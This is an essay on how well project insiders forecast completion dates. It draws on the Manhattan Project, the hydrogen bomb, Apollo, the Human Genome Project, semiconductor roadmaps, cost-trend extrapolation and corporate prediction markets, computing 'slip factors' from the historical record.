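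But Britain never built the factory, and the committee had warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount. President Roosevelt approved the full American programme on 28 December 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the work. That was about 17 months after the British report. Adding 17 months to the committee's forecast of the end of 1943 gives the end of May 1945, so on this reading the forecast was only about two months early.

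This is too generous, because American scientists had been working on the problem during those 17 months. The Americans also spent far more than the committee had expected. The committee had estimated that a factory making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. By the end of 1942, American engineers estimated that a plant with the same output would cost $150 million.

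In March 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research office, told Roosevelt that a bomb would apparently need less material than Bush had thought, although "the time schedule on this remains unchanged" (Bush, 1942, *Bush-FDR Letter*). He gave no date in the letter, so the schedule can't be checked against what happened. But in December, scientists thought that a bomb would need 2.5 to 3 times as much material as they had estimated in June.

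Bush also chaired the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the Manhattan Project. The committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) estimated the chances of starting to produce one bomb a month by three dates: "extremely small" before June 1944, somewhat better before January 1945, and good before or during the first half of 1945. This was close to a probability forecast, though in words rather than percentages. It was also accurate, since the United States bombed Hiroshima about five weeks after that period ended.

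The committee's opening summary was more optimistic. It gave the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945 as the best estimate, without mentioning the chances. An official who read only the summary would have expected bombs up to six months earlier than one who also read the schedule. The committee was asking for another $315 million, and a bomb that came after the war would have been much harder to justify. But if the committee had meant to deceive its readers, it would presumably have left out the later dates.

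By February 1944 the committee was even more hopeful. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued in 1943 that a bomb could use less material if explosives squeezed it fast enough, a method called implosion. Nobody had yet shown that implosion was feasible, but the committee told Roosevelt that if it proved so, there was a chance, "and a fair one", of producing the first bomb in late autumn 1944, according to *Manhattan*, the US Army's official history (Jones, 1985).

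In August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave two schedules to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. If implosion worked, Groves expected five to eleven bombs between March and June 1945. If it failed, he expected one bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year, all using the simpler gun method, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

The table measures the implosion forecasts to the first test, on 16 July 1945, and the others to Hiroshima.

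| Date of estimate | What the insiders expected | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | 1.65 |
| December 1942, summary | Production from about 1 January 1945 | 1.29 |
| December 1942, schedule | A good chance of production by 30 June 1945 | 1.04 |
| February 1944 | A fair chance of a bomb by late autumn 1944, if implosion worked | About 1.8 |
| August 1944 | Implosion bombs from March 1945 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
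| August 1944 | A gun bomb by 1 August 1945 | 1.01 |
| February 1945 | An implosion test by 4 July 1945 | 1.09 |
| April 1945 | A gun bomb by about 1 August 1945 | 1.05 |

The slip factors ended up close to 1 but didn't fall steadily. In 1944, insiders counting on implosion missed by about as much as the British had in 1941, despite having three more years of data. A near deadline doesn't guarantee a small slip factor either, as Ed Moses's 2012 forecast at Livermore showed.

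Groves may also have been a little lucky. At the end of 1944, nobody could estimate accurately when a bomb would be ready or guarantee that it would work, according to a U.S. Army history (1957). Insiders could not predict with certainty until March 1945 that they would have a bomb to test in July. On 25 April, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told President Truman that the United States would "in all probability" have the weapon within four months, and it did.

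Even then, some well-placed people expected the bomb to fail. Admiral William Leahy, one of the few senior officers who knew about the project, told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." His expertise was in conventional explosives, which work quite differently from nuclear ones.

### The plutonium crisis

Until the summer of 1944, the project's leaders planned to use the gun method for plutonium as well as uranium. Most of the staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, considered implosion a sideline. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer worked on it in relative obscurity because the officer in charge of weapons engineering had given it a low priority. As late as March 1944, the plutonium gun seemed almost certain to work.

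That spring, Los Alamos received plutonium from a pilot reactor. Tests showed it contained an unwanted form of the metal, and the full-sized reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, would make far more of it. A gun would bring two pieces of Hanford plutonium together too slowly, so the bomb would go off too early and fizzle. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but nobody could measure the problem until a reactor had made enough plutonium. The project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July. Building a plant to remove the unwanted plutonium would have taken many months.

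Hanford's plutonium was now useless for the war unless implosion worked, which seemed unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised Los Alamos within weeks to concentrate on implosion. The first tests of the favoured design were so unpromising that in December Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped run the project, decided to save all the uranium for the gun-type bomb. The implosion work then improved unexpectedly. In late February Oppenheimer's staff chose a model to manufacture, and they tested it less than five months later. Groves (1945) wrote in *The Test* that it was successful "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone".

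The insiders were poor at judging which method would work. They gave up one that had seemed almost certain to succeed, and they nearly dismissed the one they later tested first. They were much better at forecasting when they would have some kind of bomb, because only one method had to succeed. The crisis didn't affect the uranium gun, which didn't depend on Hanford or on implosion. In April 1945 Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring, but he still expected the gun bomb around 1 August.

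In the earlier of his two August schedules, Groves expected at least five implosion bombs by the end of June 1945, but he had none by then. An outsider who saw only the date he got right would overrate him as a forecaster.

### Why the late estimates were good

By 1945, forecasting the uranium bomb was largely a matter of arithmetic:

days remaining = (material needed − material in hand) ÷ daily output

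A project that needs 100 units of material, has 40 and makes 0.6 a day would finish in 100 days. If output were 10% lower than expected, it would finish in 111 days, a slip factor of 1.11. If the scientists instead discovered that they needed 250 units, it would finish in 350 days, a slip factor of 3.5.

The scientists had made a correction of about that size in 1942. By early 1945, experiments at Los Alamos had confirmed their estimate of how much uranium the gun-type bomb would need, and the factories were running. The people in charge could measure the output every week, and only a serious breakdown would have delayed the bomb by much.

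The change had begun in late 1942, when the Military Policy Committee noted that the project had mainly been scientific research and now had to apply the scientific principles. In November the committee had appointed a group of industrial engineers to review everything from a manufacturing standpoint. But some of the science was still unsettled. Physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, and they were less sure of plutonium. The committee's forecast was good partly because it gave a range of dates to allow for this uncertainty.

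By August 1945, Groves was forecasting to the day. He had expected the next implosion bomb to be ready for use after 24 August. On 10 August, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacture and that the bomb should be ready after 17 or 18 August. Japan surrendered before either this forecast or the one in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* could be fairly tested. In the schedule, output rose from three bombs in August to seven in December.

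The project pursued several methods of producing bomb material at once in case some failed. In June 1942 it had four, and its leaders hoped to narrow them to one or two within six months. In December they still thought it too risky to pursue fewer than three. The reviewing engineers thought that gaseous diffusion, which separated uranium, had the best overall chance of success, and that the plutonium reactors might deliver soonest. They considered electromagnetic separation of uranium impractical at its current capacity, because it would need at least 22,000 units to make a kilogram a day. Conant disagreed because he thought it was the only method that might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. The leaders compromised and kept it, and the electromagnetic plant later did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

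If three routes each have an even chance of being ready by a given date, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one will be ready is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Unlike the Manhattan Project, most projects, such as ITER, need every supplier to deliver. If seven suppliers each independently have a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them are is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The Manhattan Project's routes weren't fully independent, because a mistake about how much material a bomb needed could have delayed all of them. But the plutonium crisis affected only one kind of material, and having several routes protected the project against that kind of setback.

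The Military Policy Committee had estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, but admitted that it couldn't give even an approximately exact figure. The project cost about $2 billion, five times as much, and Flyvbjerg and his colleagues would have scored it as a disaster. The committee's schedule had a slip factor of only 1.04 to 1.29, but to some extent the government met the date by overrunning the budget.

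In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), Roosevelt wrote that Bush should push the work "with due regard to time", and added, "This is very much of the essence." In December the committee said that its dates held only if the project got the highest priority for materials, equipment and people. Otherwise, nobody could predict when production would begin, and the project might not be worth continuing during the war. Roosevelt funded the project, so the committee's forecast got a fair test. NASA had similar support during Apollo, and the spending helped its insiders keep to their date. The fusion researchers of 1976 also made their dates conditional on money, but Congress didn't provide it.

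The forecasters also had a different audience from most insiders in the earlier cases. Marshall and Stimson were planning a war around the project, and by the end of 1944 the Army was training a bomber squadron to deliver the weapon. Once the money was committed, Groves had little to gain from predicting an early date and could expect awkward questions if he missed it. In late July, Stimson had to ask Truman for a public statement by 1 August because, as he wrote in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, the schedule was "progressing so rapidly".

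### A hydrogen bomb that nobody had scheduled

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The physicist Edward Teller had been keen to build one since 1942. In September 1943, Oppenheimer decided to concentrate on the atomic bomb and left the hydrogen bomb to a small theoretical group under Teller. In April 1946, Teller led a conference at Los Alamos on his design, known as the Super, and the participants concluded in their report that it would probably work. They had far less evidence for this conclusion than the atomic bomb's designers had for theirs in 1945. Nobody could test the main process without building the whole bomb, so they relied on simplified calculations.

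After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush to develop the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. The committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and Conant sat on, advised against it in October, largely on moral grounds. But it also estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This estimate is unusually good evidence of what the members believed, because a longer one would have helped their case.

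Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead anyway. That year the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the design by hand and found that it would need much more tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. Further calculations by Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that even with enough tritium, the fusion would die out instead of spreading through the fuel. A run on an early electronic computer gave a similar result. These few months of more careful calculations showed that the Super, which Teller had been working on for eight years, almost certainly wouldn't work.

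Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller came up with a different design. The United States tested a device based on it on 1 November 1952, about 20 months later. The test came three years after the advisory committee's estimate, instead of the estimated five, which gives a slip factor of 0.6. The device was far too big to be a practical weapon, but in 1954, within the five years, the United States tested versions that aircraft could carry.

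The committee's forecast came true, but the design that its members knew about had failed. A forecaster in 1949 should have reasoned along these lines:

chance of success = chance the known design works + chance it fails × chance of finding another in time

Suppose the known design had a 20% chance of working, and there was a 45% chance of finding a replacement in time if it failed. The overall chance of success would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 56%, which is better than even. Los Alamos could refine its estimate of the first number by calculating, and in 1950 it did. But it couldn't have worked out the second from private data, since nobody can measure how close people are to an idea they haven't had. Perhaps the committee allowed for this when it asked for an imaginative effort.

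At the end of 1950, the best-informed insiders had good reason to forecast a much later date than the committee had. They knew, unlike outsiders, that the Super was failing, but within months a new idea made that knowledge a poor basis for predicting the date. They could then move quickly because they already had working atomic bombs, an experienced laboratory and plenty of money.

Forecasters shouldn't conclude from one early success that a new idea will fix every failing design. Livermore was also stuck after 2012 and took another decade to ignite a capsule.

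### Germany and the Soviet Union

The insiders were much worse at forecasting when other countries would have the bomb. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. It based this partly on Germany's early start and partly on America's own schedule, and it conceded that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". In 1944 American intelligence found that Germany wouldn't have a bomb in time to affect the war, according to Houghton's dissertation. The committee's members knew as much as anyone about how to build a bomb, but they couldn't work out from that how much effort Germany was putting into one.

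Their forecasts for the Soviet Union varied widely. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up with America in three or four years. The following spring Stimson's committee on the bomb's use, which included both men, returned to the question and heard from the industrialists who had built the factories. Groves thought the Soviets might need about 20 years.

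The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves's estimate had a slip factor of about 0.2, while Bush and Conant's had one between 1.2 and 1.6. US intelligence agencies did no better than Groves. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

Groves probably knew more than anyone else about how hard it had been to build the American factories, and this seems to have misled him. He doubted that Soviet industry could do the same, and he believed the Soviets had little good uranium ore. But they found more ore than he expected and gave the project the highest priority. They also didn't have to repeat all of the Americans' work. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and spies at Los Alamos had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first test.

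The spying makes it hard to judge the scientists' estimate. Bush and Conant assumed a country would develop the bomb on its own, and without the stolen design the Soviets might have taken a year or two longer. Even so, their estimate would have been much closer than Groves's. They asked what any capable group of scientists could do, which didn't require private data about the Soviet project. Groves reasoned from his own project's difficulties and couldn't check whether his rivals faced the same ones.

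## Apollo, the Human Genome Project and chip roadmaps, where insiders could steer towards the date

Leslie Groves controlled the factories that made the American bomb, which helped him forecast when it would be ready. The people who ran NASA's Moon programme, the Human Genome Project and the big chip companies had similar power over their work, and they met several of their target dates. But they may have done so by spending more or changing the plan to fit the deadline, without foreseeing much. Their detailed plans help to show how much they foresaw, because insiders with foresight should have been roughly right about the method and the intermediate steps as well as the final date.

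### Apollo's two deadlines

President Eisenhower learned in May 1960 that NASA was planning to land people on the Moon, and asked his science adviser to study the idea, according to the introduction to NASA's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960). Six scientists, led by the chemist Donald Hornig, reported that December. They thought NASA couldn't land people there until after 1975, and that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion more than flying around the Moon.

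NASA's own staff were much more hopeful. In January 1961 the agency set up a task group to estimate the time and money needed for a Moon landing, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. In April, Vice President Lyndon Johnson told President Kennedy that America could land on the Moon by 1966 or 1967, in a memo reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*. In May, NASA asked William Fleming, an official at its headquarters, to lead a more detailed study. His committee concluded that a first attempt in 1967 was "not unreasonable", provided there was "a truly determined National effort".

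NASA told Kennedy much the same, that a landing was feasible by 1967 if he approved it and Congress paid for it, according to *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. But James Webb, NASA's administrator, knew from experience how often space projects missed their dates. He suggested that the president promise a landing by the end of the decade instead, which gave NASA another two years to solve any problems (*The NASA Position*). On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to that goal.

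A year and a half later, NASA wrote in a letter about its budget that its internal target was still the earlier date, late 1967. Its $3.7 billion operating plan for 1963 and its $6.2 billion request for 1964 were both based on that date. It had even briefly studied a landing in late 1966, but warned that this analysis was far less thorough.

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The table compares the actual flights with Kennedy's deadline and the launch schedule that Fleming's committee drew up, as *Moonport* describes it.

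| Milestone | Date forecast in 1961 | Actual date | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo crew orbits the Earth (Fleming) | Late 1964 | October 1968 | About 2.1 |
| Crew flies around the Moon (Fleming) | Late 1965 | December 1968 | About 1.7 |
| Crew lands on the Moon (Fleming) | 1967 | July 1969 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Crew lands on the Moon (Kennedy) | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |

NASA missed every internal date but met the public one with about five months to spare. The first crewed flight was nearly four years late, partly because a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts. NASA then caught up by landing nine months after that flight, when Fleming had allowed at least two years. During the delay, its astronauts had practised many of the manoeuvres in a smaller spacecraft, Gemini.

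Fleming's committee also had the wrong method. It assumed that one enormous rocket, the Nova, would send a spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface, but NASA never built the Nova. *Chariots for Apollo* describes a second committee, led by Bruce Lundin, which preferred to join the cargoes of two or three smaller rockets in Earth orbit. Lundin's committee conceded that leaving the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and sending only a small part of it down would take less fuel. NASA chose that method in 1962. Insiders had thought of it by June 1961, but neither committee had recommended it.

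The insiders got the rocket wrong and missed the first milestone by four years, so they did not foresee how the project would go. But they knew of several ways to reach the Moon, none of which needed new physics, and this made a date in the late 1960s reasonable. The date from Hornig's panel may have been right for the programme that Eisenhower would have funded, but it was wrong for Kennedy's, whose budget request for 1964 was two thirds higher than the plan for the year before.

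Webb's forecast was probably the best. He added two years, or roughly 30%, to a plan of about six and a half years because earlier projects had run late, and the margin was only just enough. If Apollo had slipped by a factor of 1.5, as the Space Shuttle did before its first flight, the landing would have come in 1971.

A margin like this works only if the staff don't use it up early. If NASA had told its contractors in 1961 that they had until the end of 1969, they might have planned to finish then, and the fire would have pushed the landing into the 1970s. NASA therefore had good reason to keep 1967 as its internal target, even though this made the public date the more realistic of the two.

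### Reading the genome by 2005

The Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA, or read its roughly three billion chemical letters in order. When scientists proposed it in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years, and many agreed. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that estimate would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985.

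The technology didn't have to improve very quickly to make him wrong. If a job would take 100 years at its starting speed, but the workers get nearly a quarter faster every year, they finish in about 15 years because they do most of the work near the end.

The project's planners counted on something like this. Advisers to the Department of Energy proposed spending $40 million in 1989, rising to $200 million a year within five years. They wanted to spend the first five to seven years mapping the genome and developing better methods. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended a 15-year project at $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. It wanted to divide the money among competing laboratories, rather than build one big sequencing centre, so that the laboratories would develop better technology sooner (Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*).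 The panel also wanted projects that could improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold.

Nobody on the panel could have known which improvements would arrive. But the planners left most of the sequencing until late in the schedule and paid several groups to make it cheaper, which made it much more likely that 15 years would be enough.

The project began in 1990, so it was due to finish in 2005. In April 1996, with more than a third of the time gone, American laboratories were only starting a pilot study of large-scale sequencing. They expected to sequence about 3% of human DNA in two years and still aimed to finish the whole genome by 2005, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). At the pilot's speed, the whole genome would have taken 67 years. To finish the other 97% by the end of 2005, the laboratories had to sequence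 about eight times faster. An outsider who looked only at how much DNA had been sequenced would have had good reason to expect a long delay.

In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, launched a rival effort to sequence the genome. Later that year the public project brought its deadline forward to 2003, and it declared the genome complete in April 2003. That was about 12.5 years after it began, a slip factor of 0.83. Celera presumably made the public laboratories hurry, but its plan was feasible only because sequencing had become much cheaper and faster, so it is hard to say how much of the early finish was due to competition. The planners in 1988 had wanted laboratories to compete but hadn't foreseen competition from a company.

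The "complete" genome of 2003 still had gaps, mostly in repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read reliably. Scientists finished the first version without gaps in January 2022, according to World Anvil's *Human Genome Project*. By that standard the slip factor is about 2.1.

Accounts differ on whether the project only ever promised the euchromatin, the less tightly packed DNA that contains most of the genes, or originally aimed for every letter of the genome. The fair standard for judging it is therefore disputed. In 2003, the project's leaders did deliver nearly everything that biologists then wanted to use. But they could also decide when to stop, which made them much more likely to meet their date than the builders of a laser that has to ignite a capsule.

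### How chipmakers pooled their plans

Unlike NASA and the genome project, chipmakers had to persuade a whole industry to move at once. They make chips by printing patterns on silicon with light, and each new generation has smaller features, so that more transistors fit in the same space. Dozens of companies make the new printing machines, chemicals, measuring tools and design software that each generation needs. Each company knows much more about its own product than about the others'.

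In the 1990s the American industry began to pool this knowledge in a "roadmap", a forecast of what chips would look like over the next 15 years and what the industry would need to make them. Spencer and Seidel describe the process in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Both worked for SEMATECH, the chipmakers' research consortium, and helped produce the roadmaps. For the 1992 edition, 11 working groups on subjects such as printing and packaging wrote drafts. About 200 people from companies, universities and the government then met in Texas for three days. They split into groups, compared results and split up again until they agreed. Nearly 300 people attended the meeting for the 1994 edition. By 2001 the roadmap was international and had more than 800 contributors, according to Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002).

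The main dates in the 1994 roadmap came from extending Moore's law, the historical trend in chip complexity, which outsiders could have done too. The organisers started by assuming that the trend would continue for another 15 years, with a fourfold gain every three years. Many experts doubted it, but they couldn't agree on how much progress would slow down, so the organisers kept the trend. The working groups then used knowledge that only insiders had to list the problems that somebody would have to solve to keep up with it.

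The list and the dates together could help make the forecast come true, because suppliers would act on it. A company that makes a new printing machine too early has no customers for it, because the matching chemicals don't exist yet. If it is late, a rival gets the business. Suppose new chips need ten suppliers, and each must decide, without talking to the others, whether to be ready in two years or in four. If they choose at random, all ten will choose two years only once in 1,024 times, so the chips will almost always take four. If a roadmap persuades all ten to expect two years, and they are all capable of it, the chips arrive in two.

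Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the chip roadmap to set development plans and investment priorities, and that the American government used it when deciding which research to fund.

The record on the size of chip features is excellent. The table counts the slip factors from 1994. The actual dates from 0.18 micrometres down are for Intel's processors. The roadmap gave dates for the first memory chips, so the comparison is rough. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

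| Smallest feature | Date forecast in 1994 | Actual date | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | 1997 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 micrometres | 2001 | 1999 | 0.71 |
| 0.13 micrometres | 2004 | 2001 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 micrometres | 2007 | 2004 (0.09) | 0.77 |
| 0.07 micrometres | 2010 | 2006 (0.065) | 0.75 |

These insiders were too pessimistic every time, which is very unusual. Their forecasts came true years early. This complicates the idea that the roadmap fulfilled itself, because a purely self-fulfilling forecast would have come true on the date it gave.

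Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, argues that the roadmap helped speed the industry up. In the early 1990s SEMATECH set out to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two, with the roadmap as its main tool. The 1994 edition still showed a three-year cycle, but the industry was already speeding up, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year cycle. After that, no company could risk slowing down while its rivals might keep going, and the industry ignored repeated calls for a slower pace to improve profits. Flamm had helped shape government policy on SEMATECH, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success. He also acknowledges that tougher global competition contributed, and we can't observe the 1990s without a roadmap to see how much.

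The roadmap was slow to predict that the faster pace would last. In 2001 it forecast that memory chips would return to a three-year cycle. Kahng, who chaired the group on chip design, added "so we have said before" when he put this forecast on a slide.

The insiders foresaw technical obstacles well. By 1995 they could see that a crucial insulating layer in the transistor would be only about one molecule thick by 2005 if it kept shrinking, according to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*. That gave the industry ten years to find a substitute before the problem could cause delays. Kahng's slides from 2002 show that insiders expected fast processors to need a new insulating material in 2007 or later, and Intel began selling processors with such a material in November 2007.

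### Clock speeds, extreme ultraviolet light and Intel's 10-nanometre process

The same people, using the same process, were badly wrong about how fast processors would run. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second, measured in billions (gigahertz, or GHz). Design & Reuse reported that the 1999 roadmap forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005. The 2001 edition raised that to about 5.2 GHz and forecast 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

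In 2005 Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz. The 1999 forecast for that year was 9% too high, and the 2001 forecast, made with two more years of data, was 36% too high. By 2016 most processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz, less than a seventh of the forecast. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, which was still below the forecast for 2007, so the slip factor for that forecast was already at least 3.8.

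The main reason was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and to the square of the voltage:

power ∝ number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

In the ideal case, a new generation of chips has twice as many transistors. Each has 0.7 times the capacitance and runs at 0.7 times the voltage, with a clock 1.4 times as fast. Power depends on the product of these factors, with voltage squared, so it changes by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.96, and the chip gets no hotter. But chipmakers could no longer cut the voltage that quickly. Kahng's slides give a voltage factor of 0.85 instead of 0.7, which raises the result to 2 × 0.7 × 0.72 × 1.4, or about 1.4. After four generations the chip would use about four times as much power, and it would melt or need an impractical cooling system.

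The insiders knew most of this. Kahng warned in 2002 that designers couldn't keep doubling the clock speed with each generation, and suggested giving chips several slower processors instead, which is what the industry did. Yet the published table still included 28.8 GHz. That figure may not have been a forecast. Kahng listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" as one of the roadmap's problems, and the roadmap used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. The 2007 edition finally cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year.

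Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light came into use for making chips more than a decade later than the industry had forecast. Finer features need light with a shorter wavelength, and EUV's wavelength is about a fourteenth as long as that of the light it was meant to replace. But air and glass absorb EUV, so engineers had to build a machine that used mirrors in a vacuum. They also had to develop a new kind of light source. In the late 1990s the industry expected to use EUV in about 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk (2014). A writer at SemiWiki recalled that the forecast had slipped to 2009 by 2003, and to 2011 by 2005. Chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV in 2019, according to *A 20-year dream becomes reality* by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines.

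The 2003 forecast has a slip factor of about 2.7 and the 2005 forecast about 2.3. These are roughly as bad as ITER's early schedules, even though chipmakers were usually good at meeting dates. The SemiWiki writer was no more accurate, but he was too pessimistic. Some years before 2019, he declared of EUV, "It's not happening."

The delay to EUV did little harm to the roadmap's other dates. Engineers kept using the old wavelength to print features far smaller than people had thought it could, first by putting water between the lens and the silicon, and later by printing each layer in several passes. The industry also dropped an intermediate wavelength it had planned to use in 2007. Customers wanted smaller features and didn't care how chipmakers printed them. Although the date for EUV itself depended on a single method, the industry could be wrong about that method and still deliver smaller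 features on time, much as the bomb project could with its parallel routes.

A single company can run out of alternatives, as Intel did. In about 2003 it planned to be the first to use EUV in mass production, in 2009, but it didn't use EUV in volume until 2023. Its 10-nanometre process, originally planned for 2016, still used the old light. In July 2015 Intel delayed the process to the second half of 2017, and it shipped these processors in large numbers only in 2019. The July 2015 forecast therefore has a slip factor of 1.6 to 2. Intel had access to the industry's roadmap and all its own factory data, and had delivered a new generation about every two years for more than a decade. That record was a poor guide because Intel was trying to shrink features by an unusually large amount with printing methods that were near their limit. Its Taiwanese rival TSMC kept advancing, so the industry as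 a whole stayed close to schedule.

The next test is High-NA, a version of EUV with larger optics that can print even finer features. The first machines became available in 2024, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that 14A, the first process to rely on them for its most critical layers, should enter trial production in 2027. Because the machines are already in factories, insiders' dates for them deserve far more trust than the EUV dates of 2003 did, although the 2027 date is for trial production rather than for chips that customers can buy.

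### What past costs can predict

The roadmap's main dates came from extending a trend, which an outsider could also do. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this method works on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each possible year in the data, they fitted a trend to the preceding few years and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

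They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the technology's average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line. The variance of the forecast error is then:

variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, and the second, τ²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off each year. With five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years ahead, and at ten years the second is twice the first.

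The cost of transistors, for example, fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms, or about 39%, with a *K* of 0.24 estimated from 37 yearly changes. The middle forecast for five years ahead is e^(−0.50 × 5), or about 8% of the present cost. The standard deviation, in logarithms, is 0.24 × √(5 + 25/37), or about 0.57. This gives the cost a 95% chance of being between about 3% and 25% of its present level.

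This range is too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the average squared error was about twice what the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Doubling the variance widens the range to about 2% to 40%. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, though there were fewer long forecasts to check.

An outsider can also use the method to assess an insider's date. Suppose an insider says that the cost of a transistor will fall tenfold within three years. On the trend, that should take ln(10) ÷ 0.50, or 4.6 years. With the doubled variance, the chance of it happening within three years is about 9%. The insider may well be right, but he needs evidence that the cost will fall that much faster than the trend.

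An insider could show that he knows about a shock that hasn't reached the price yet, such as a much cheaper process that already works in his factory. Or he could show that the trend itself is about to change, because whatever caused the past gains is running out or something new is replacing it. A general feeling that the work is going well isn't enough, because the past trend already includes years when the work went well.

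Before 2001, chip clock speeds had doubled about every two years. Extending that trend from the 1.7 GHz of 2001 would have given a forecast of about 13.5 GHz for 2007. The chipmakers forecast 6.7 GHz, because they knew that about half of the past gain had come from doing less work in each clock cycle, and that they couldn't keep reducing that work much longer. When they revised the roadmap in 2007, they started from 4.7 GHz, so their private knowledge had removed most of the error.

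An insider's production plans may help less than one would think. Wright's law, which links falling costs to the total amount a producer has made, is a natural improvement on a plain time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond suggest using trend extrapolation alongside expert forecasts, not instead of them, though they note that for several decades experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. But their test favoured trends more than real forecasting would, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen. One of those was nuclear power, whose cost had risen, and a forecaster at the start of the nuclear age wouldn't have known to leave it out.

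The method also works only for products with a price history. In 1961 nobody could have fitted a trend to the cost of landing on the Moon. Kennedy had only NASA's engineering plans, the record of delayed space projects that Webb had in mind, and his own willingness to pay.

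## Whether the people closest to a project forecast it best

NASA's planners and Intel's engineers had private data about their projects, but they also had a stake in them. In a large company, colleagues on other teams may see much of the same data without having promised anyone a completion date. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied employees who bet on company business at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company ("Firm X"). Their Google data included who worked on which project, so they could compare project insiders with other employees.

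### A bet on Gmail chat

A prediction market lets people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) describes one at Google, where employees traded with play money called Goobles. One question was whether Google would launch chat inside Gmail by the end of the quarter. A "yes" ticket paid one Gooble if it did, and a "no" ticket paid one if it didn't.

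Suppose "yes" tickets cost 0.60 Goobles each. A member of the chat team thinks the launch has a 75% chance of being on time, so he buys 100 "yes" tickets for 60 Goobles and expects a profit of 0.75 × 100 − 60 = 15. An engineer on another team puts the chance at 40%. Google's rules let her swap 100 Goobles for 100 "yes" tickets and 100 "no" tickets. She sells him the "yes" tickets for 60 Goobles, so the "no" tickets she keeps cost her 40. She expects a profit of 0.60 × 100 − 40 = 20.

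If chat launches on time, the buyer gains 40 Goobles and the seller loses 40. If it's late, the buyer loses 60 and the seller gains 60. If people who expect a delay keep selling, the price falls, and managers can read the latest price as a rough probability of an on-time launch.

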